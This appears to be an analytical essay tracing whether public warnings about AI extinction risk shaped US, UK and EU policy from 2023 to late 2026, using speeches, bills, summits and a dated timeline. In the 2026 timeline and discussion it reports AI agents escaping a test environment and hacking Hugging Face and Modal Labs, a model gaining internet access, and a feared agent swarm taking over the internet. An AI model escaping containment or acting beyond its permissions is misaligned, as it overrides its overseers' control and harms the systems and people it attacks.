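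Jacobson and colleagues think the period of easy cooperation is ending as AI companies lobby more effectively and proposals become more demanding. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democratic-leaning states now lead on AI legislation.

### Counting mentions of AGI in legislatures

The simplest measure of policy attention is how often legislators mention a subject. In 75 countries, mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the number in 2016, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. That count includes speeches about farm robots and exam cheating. Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of "AGI", "superintelligence" or "extinction" for Congress, the UK Parliament or the European Parliament. Members of the European Parliament speak in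 many languages, so a search for "AGI" would miss a French member who said "intelligence artificielle générale".

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, is the closest evidence for Congress. Its author had one language model search for every member's public statements on AI and another score them. About 20 members, or 4% of Congress, seemed to take AGI seriously, and the search found no substantial quotation about AI from 151 members. The author describes the scores as noisy, and some are generous. One congressman was counted as taking AGI seriously for saying that AI would be among the century's most consequential technologies, a remark that doesn't mention AGI.

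The post names 21 members and describes seven as concerned only or mainly with the race against China. Others sound more like the scientists who warn of extinction. Representative Brad Sherman compared humanity's prospects to those of the Neanderthals after our ancestors arrived. In the post's quotations, no member describes AGI as a test of civilisation.

A word count would miss these distinctions. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines (US Congress, 2025). He said the machines were a form of AGI, then warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reasonably treats the hearing as a sign of new awareness. But the committee's subject was the Chinese Communist Party, so the speech is poor evidence of concern about humanity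 as a whole.

Other mentions aren't warnings. A Senate bill summarised by Congress Docket refers to AGI repeatedly because it would require the Pentagon to write a strategy for adopting AGI. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) used both "AGI" and "superintelligence" to describe other people's predictions, under the heading "Fears About God-Like AI". The count would also include any legislator who mocked the idea of superintelligence.

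Repetition inflates the numbers further. On 3 December 2025, the British technology minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". Baroness Lloyd gave the same reply in the House of Lords two weeks later, and Narayan used nearly the same words about AGI in January. A search would count three ministerial statements of concern, although officials probably drafted the text only once.

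A rise in mentions can also reflect a successful campaign. The Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. In the first debate, Lord Fairfax called its arrival "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt opened the second, on an international moratorium, by thanking the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI claims in its *2025 Impact report* to have "sparked" two Lords debates. Such debates show that a campaign can put a subject on the agenda, but they are not independent evidence that Parliament had become worried.

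Signatures are a more demanding measure, since a member has to endorse a particular text. According to lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 British parliamentarians, 93 of them at Westminster, had signed the group's statement on extinction risk and regulation by May 2026. Members of a community that works with ControlAI wrote the post. They also counted meetings, which a count of speeches would leave out, and found at least 530 documented ones about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from October 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

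A debate also doesn't commit a government to anything. The minister's reply to Lord Hunt, in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), began with AI's "transformative potential" for science, public services and growth. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members of Congress spoke openly about their fears. But one of them, Maxwell Frost, said he had no faith in Congress to put "common sense guardrails in place", according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*.

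Counting laws avoids the problem of empty talk, but Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) cautions that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. The total also doesn't show the direction of policy. In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI found that legislative activity on AI was growing at every level of government, while US federal policy was moving towards deregulation.

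## Tracing public warnings to policy, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 European leaders repeated almost word for word a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and Britain held an international summit on the most capable systems. By 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were calling for slower development, but as of early December Congress had not passed a law in response. The Trump administration's measures that year followed new AI abilities and security incidents more closely than they followed open letters. The officials quoted below spoke of risk, innovation, jobs or China, and none called AI a test of humanity.

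### How process tracing works

Process tracing means studying a single decision through evidence of how people reached it, such as speeches, drafts, minutes and dates. It suits questions about policy because nobody can rerun 2023 without the open letters to see what would have changed. The researcher first writes down what evidence each explanation predicts, then checks the record for it.

| Evidence | If a warning moved the decision | If something else did |
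|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials change course soon after the warning | Their plans predate it, or change only after an election or incident |
| Words | Speeches and drafts repeat its distinctive phrases | Officials give other reasons, or borrow the phrases after deciding |
| Documents | Minutes and emails show officials discussing it | They show officials discussing lobbyists, polls or a new AI model |
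| Content | The measures address the danger it described | The measures address electricity prices, say, or jobs |

Some of this evidence can rule an explanation out. For example, a letter published in March cannot have caused a decision taken in February. Political scientists call the requirement that the letter came first a hoop test, because an explanation has to jump through it to survive. Passing the test is only weak support, since many other events also happened before the decision. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising unless the explanation were true, such as a private minute in which a minister says the letter changed her mind. Governments keep most minutes secret for years, so failing to find one is little reason to think the letter had no effect.

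Most evidence falls between these extremes, and its weight depends on how likely it would be under each explanation:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if the warning mattered) / P(evidence if it did not)

When an official quotes a warning in a speech, that can be evidence that the warning influenced a decision. If officials quote a warning in, say, 60% of the cases where it influenced them and 20% of the cases where it didn't (invented figures), the quotation raises even odds to 3:1. If speechwriters borrow striking lines equally often in both cases, the quotation is no evidence. Officials' own explanations need to be weighed in the same way, because a minister would rather credit scientists than lobbyists.

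### 2023: a warning of extinction enters official speeches

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The letter warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and questioned whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", according to a review of research on existential risk (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Both texts describe the dangers of AI in terms of risk, without judging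 humanity's character.

No government ordered the pause, but in April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act replied to the letter. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed with its core message, and they called for a world summit on AI. Their reply is good evidence that legislators had read the letter and taken it seriously. It doesn't show that the letter produced the act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Parliament's committees voted for rules on the large models behind chatbots on 11 May 2023. The extinction statement came out on 30 May, too late to influence that vote, so it fails the hoop test. The pause letter and ChatGPT both came early enough to pass, so the test can't separate their influence.

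The clearest example of a policymaker repeating a warning's wording is Ursula von der Leyen's annual address to the Parliament that September. The Commission's president repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about "the risk of extinction from AI", then proposed an international panel of experts on AI, similar to the one on climate change. The warning gave her a way to justify the proposal, but it is unknown whether she would have made it anyway.

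Bareis and colleagues also cite the October 2024 appointment of Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both texts, to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This is weaker evidence, because Bengio is one of the world's most prominent AI researchers and a natural choice whatever he had signed.

Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the best evidence that a public warning influenced a government's agenda. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 24 May. He announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the publication of the extinction statement, which they and others had signed. In a speech in October he quoted the statement and said that in extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely", but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. At the summit, 28 countries, including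 the United States and China, and the EU agreed on a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an institute to test advanced models, which addresses the danger the signatories had described.

The timing, wording and content are equally consistent with influence from the public statement and with private persuasion. The executives who signed the statement had talked to Sunak a week earlier, and officials may have begun planning the summit before the statement was published. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead on AI, which would have been a reason to hold a summit even without the statement.

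### 2024 and 2025: innovation and the race with China

California's bill SB 1047 had an unusually direct link to the extinction statement. According to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety helped draft it. The bill would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large AI companies liable for harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. (Bareis and colleagues date the veto to August. The difference matters for process tracing, because opponents lobbied Newsom in the weeks between.)

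In his veto message, Newsom acknowledged the danger, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could create a "false sense of security" and hold back innovation. He also mentioned how many leading AI companies are based in California.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. One would expect a veto message about innovation whether lobbying decided the matter or Newsom honestly thought the bill was badly designed. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices. That also fits both explanations. The veto shows that an official can accept a warning and still reject the law supported by the people who gave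 it.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists as defunct, had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The election explains the revocation, because the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal the order. Some people connect the change in federal policy to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model alarmed investors later in January 2025. DeepSeek does not explain the revocation, but it may have hardened the language that followed.

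Vice President JD Vance used that language in February 2025 at the Paris summit, a successor to Bletchley. He told the delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He talked about opportunity and promised a policy that favoured workers. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

In July 2025 the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race*, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists among federal documents. Trump's introduction, which Chiang reproduces on a personal website, uses the language of a race rather than a test of civilisation, calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

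Bareis and colleagues, by contrast, call Elon Musk's alliance with Trump perhaps the most striking example of existential-risk thinking meeting political power. They add that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of US policy. But these ties show only access to power. If worry about extinction had motivated the new administration, its first measures should have addressed that risk. Instead, Trump repealed the reporting rule, and Vance mocked talk of safety.

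### The Statement on Superintelligence and the objection about China

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, replied that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion.

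Roussel and colleagues used game theory to argue that a moratorium could serve a state's own interests. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, against it.

A simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose the rival has paused, losing is worth nothing, and racing would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Then

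value of racing = 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15*C* = 0.68 − 0.15*C*

value of pausing = 0.5

Pausing is better if *C* is above 1.2, meaning that the state considers a catastrophe at least slightly worse than a safe win is good. But if the rival is racing, pausing may let it win, so each state has to trust that the other has stopped. Roussel and colleagues find that states are most tempted to race when they are closely matched.

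In this model, a warning can change policy by raising a government's estimate of *C*. Roussel and colleagues argue that the estimate is rising, citing open letters and public polls as part of their evidence. These show what scientists and voters think, but leaders such as Trump and Xi Jinping make the decision. In September 2026 Trump said that people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", which suggests that he put the expected cost of a catastrophe near zero.

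### From "Pacing the Frontier" to three bills

The dates matter more in 2026 because warnings, incidents and decisions came within weeks of one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) covers the events up to July, except for the June order, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes. OpenAI reported its September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

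| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased model Claude Mythos can find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order creating a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs |
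| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after one gains limited internet access |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord with the White House |

In their letter, the employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included senior executives. The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). One supporter, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the expected acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that people must coordinate "to survive". OpenAI also backed the letter in a statement, but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future"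 (reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

Amodei went further in September. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called a substantial slowdown untenable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He does not cite an open letter or a judgement about humanity's maturity as a reason. But he took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees and linked to their website, so the name of his plan seems to have come from their letter and his reasons from the incidents.

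He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Sam Altman, Musk and Google's AI leaders supported him.

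Trump answered the next day. He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said of the lead over China that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Sacks did not object to companies slowing down on their own, but he wanted them disciplined by product liability rather than a government approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

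Two weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, but relies on companies to police themselves. Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

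On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term applies to official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). A federal notice about software that sorts tax forms could now contain it, so official mentions of superintelligence after 29 September 2026 can be counted as signs of concern only if each is read in context.

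In November, Amodei turned his proposals into principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still rejects a general pause. By then, members of Congress had their own proposals, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

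- Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow.

None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act resembles Amodei's plan closely enough to suggest a connection, but evaluators inside companies are an old idea, and Amodei himself points to bank supervision as a precedent. Dated drafts or emails between congressional staff and Anthropic would be much better evidence of a connection than the resemblance is.

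### Diplomacy in late 2026

On 2 October, days after Xi visited Washington, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused to cooperate with China on AI safety. Yet the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control".

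The two governments usually talk about competition, but here they talk about risk. This is poor evidence that the warnings of 2026 worked, because Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and diplomats tend to reuse wording that both sides have accepted.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries on 23 November 2026 to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Tracing such a call to public warnings may mean going back several years. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, Guterres told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat and that "we must take those warnings seriously". He said openly that these warnings had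 influenced him. His 2026 call continued a position he had held for three years, so the newer letters aren't needed to explain it.

### What else could explain the decisions of 2026

New AI abilities and incidents best explain Trump's measures. He signed the June order eight weeks before the employees' letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The order sets up a cybersecurity clearinghouse, a fitting response to a model that can break into software. Axios reports that Mythos had jolted the administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. Basu describes the September accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures.

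Incidents and warnings are hard to separate, though. The public learned of Mythos and the Hugging Face attack because Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed them, and such a disclosure is a warning backed by evidence. Warnings can also suggest a remedy to officials who already want one. Amodei proposed outside evaluators, and 17 days later the accord provided for them. This is the strongest hint that a public warning influenced Trump's policy that year, although it concerns one provision of a voluntary text.

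The main provisions of the three congressional proposals concern evaluations of powerful models and the authority to block them. They fit poorly with the explanation that fear for jobs drove the proposals, which would lead one to expect retraining schemes or taxes on automation, or that protests against data centres did, which would suggest rules on electricity and water. Local protests may still explain why Congress took up AI at all, since a legislator worried about angry voters can respond with a bill on a different part of the subject. Superville and Tang report that AI had become a major election issue largely because of data centres, and that candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from the centres.

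Lobbying is the hardest cause to assess because most of it happens in private. OpenAI published a plan for federal rules in the first week of June, and Altman met congressional leaders that same week. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft at about the same time. This timing shows that OpenAI had access while legislators were writing, but not how this affected the draft.

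### Do grand warnings serve AI companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The usual mechanism is the fixed cost of complying. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends 20%. The large company may gain more from losing a competitor than it pays for the audits. Frightening talk about the future of humanity would help it to get such rules. (The figures are only an illustration.)

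Some of the record supports this suspicion. OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' letter. In his September essay, Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but it is also what a market leader would want. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise thinks regulation is necessary but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

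There are good replies to the charge that these warnings are commercially motivated. Hinton, Bengio and many other signatories of the open letters don't run AI companies. The limits Amodei proposes on self-improving AI would first affect the leading developers, including his own company, which has already let outside evaluators in. A rich company can afford that, so it's only modest evidence of sincerity. A commercial interest also doesn't make a warning false. Basu reports that Anthropic tells investors in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to disclose serious risks in such documents, and few investors would see this one as a selling point.

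The charge also applies to the other side. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, accuses Sacks in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering policy to benefit an industry in which he has extensive investments. Companies that want to avoid regulation gain when people dismiss the danger as panic.

Regulatory capture is a poor explanation of policy up to December 2026. Most of the large companies that took a position on SB 1047 opposed it. When their leaders later asked for federal limits, they got a voluntary accord from a president who thought the danger exaggerated. The accord suits the companies quite well, but they hardly needed their warnings to get it, since the administration already preferred cooperation to regulation.

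### Do warnings crowd out present harms?

Experiments have found little sign that headlines about extinction make readers care less about present harms. The distraction hypothesis could still be true of policy, because a legislature has limited time and staff. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future harms could in principle support each other. They think this mutual support fails when people calculate the value of preventing extinction by counting everyone who might ever live.

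A small example shows why. Suppose one policy will certainly save a million lives, while another lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If ten trillion people could live in the future, the second policy saves

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 million lives

on average, and wins by a factor of ten. A larger guess about the future population would let it beat almost anything, including protection against discrimination or surveillance. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities are opinions presented as measurements, and that rights should not be traded against such totals. They add that talk of superintelligence is comfortable for companies, because it concerns a danger that does not threaten their present business.

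Their objection to the arithmetic is sound, but the warnings of 2026 mostly didn't depend on that arithmetic. Amodei's fear of a swarm that takes over the internet within a year gives people alive today enough reason to act. Limits on how fast companies may improve their models would also greatly affect current business.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, placed a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of the four senators who led the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI in 2023. Loi and colleagues say this demonstrates a direct channel of influence, but it demonstrates only access. To show distraction, they would need evidence that the forums neglected present harms as a result, and the programme suggests otherwise. Of the nine forums, one was about alignment and "doomsday scenarios", while others covered workers, elections, privacy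 and copyright.

The main measures of 2023 also give no sign that warnings of extinction drew attention away from present harms. Biden's executive order dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and privacy as well as dangerous models. The EU's AI Act, which regulates the use of AI in hiring, credit and policing, still passed after von der Leyen spoke of extinction.

Federal policy paid less attention to AI's present harms in 2025, when officials were talking about winning a race. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed its provisions on discrimination along with its safety reports. The July plan then called for the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. So far, there is better evidence that talk of competition with China has displaced rules on present harms than that warnings of extinction have.
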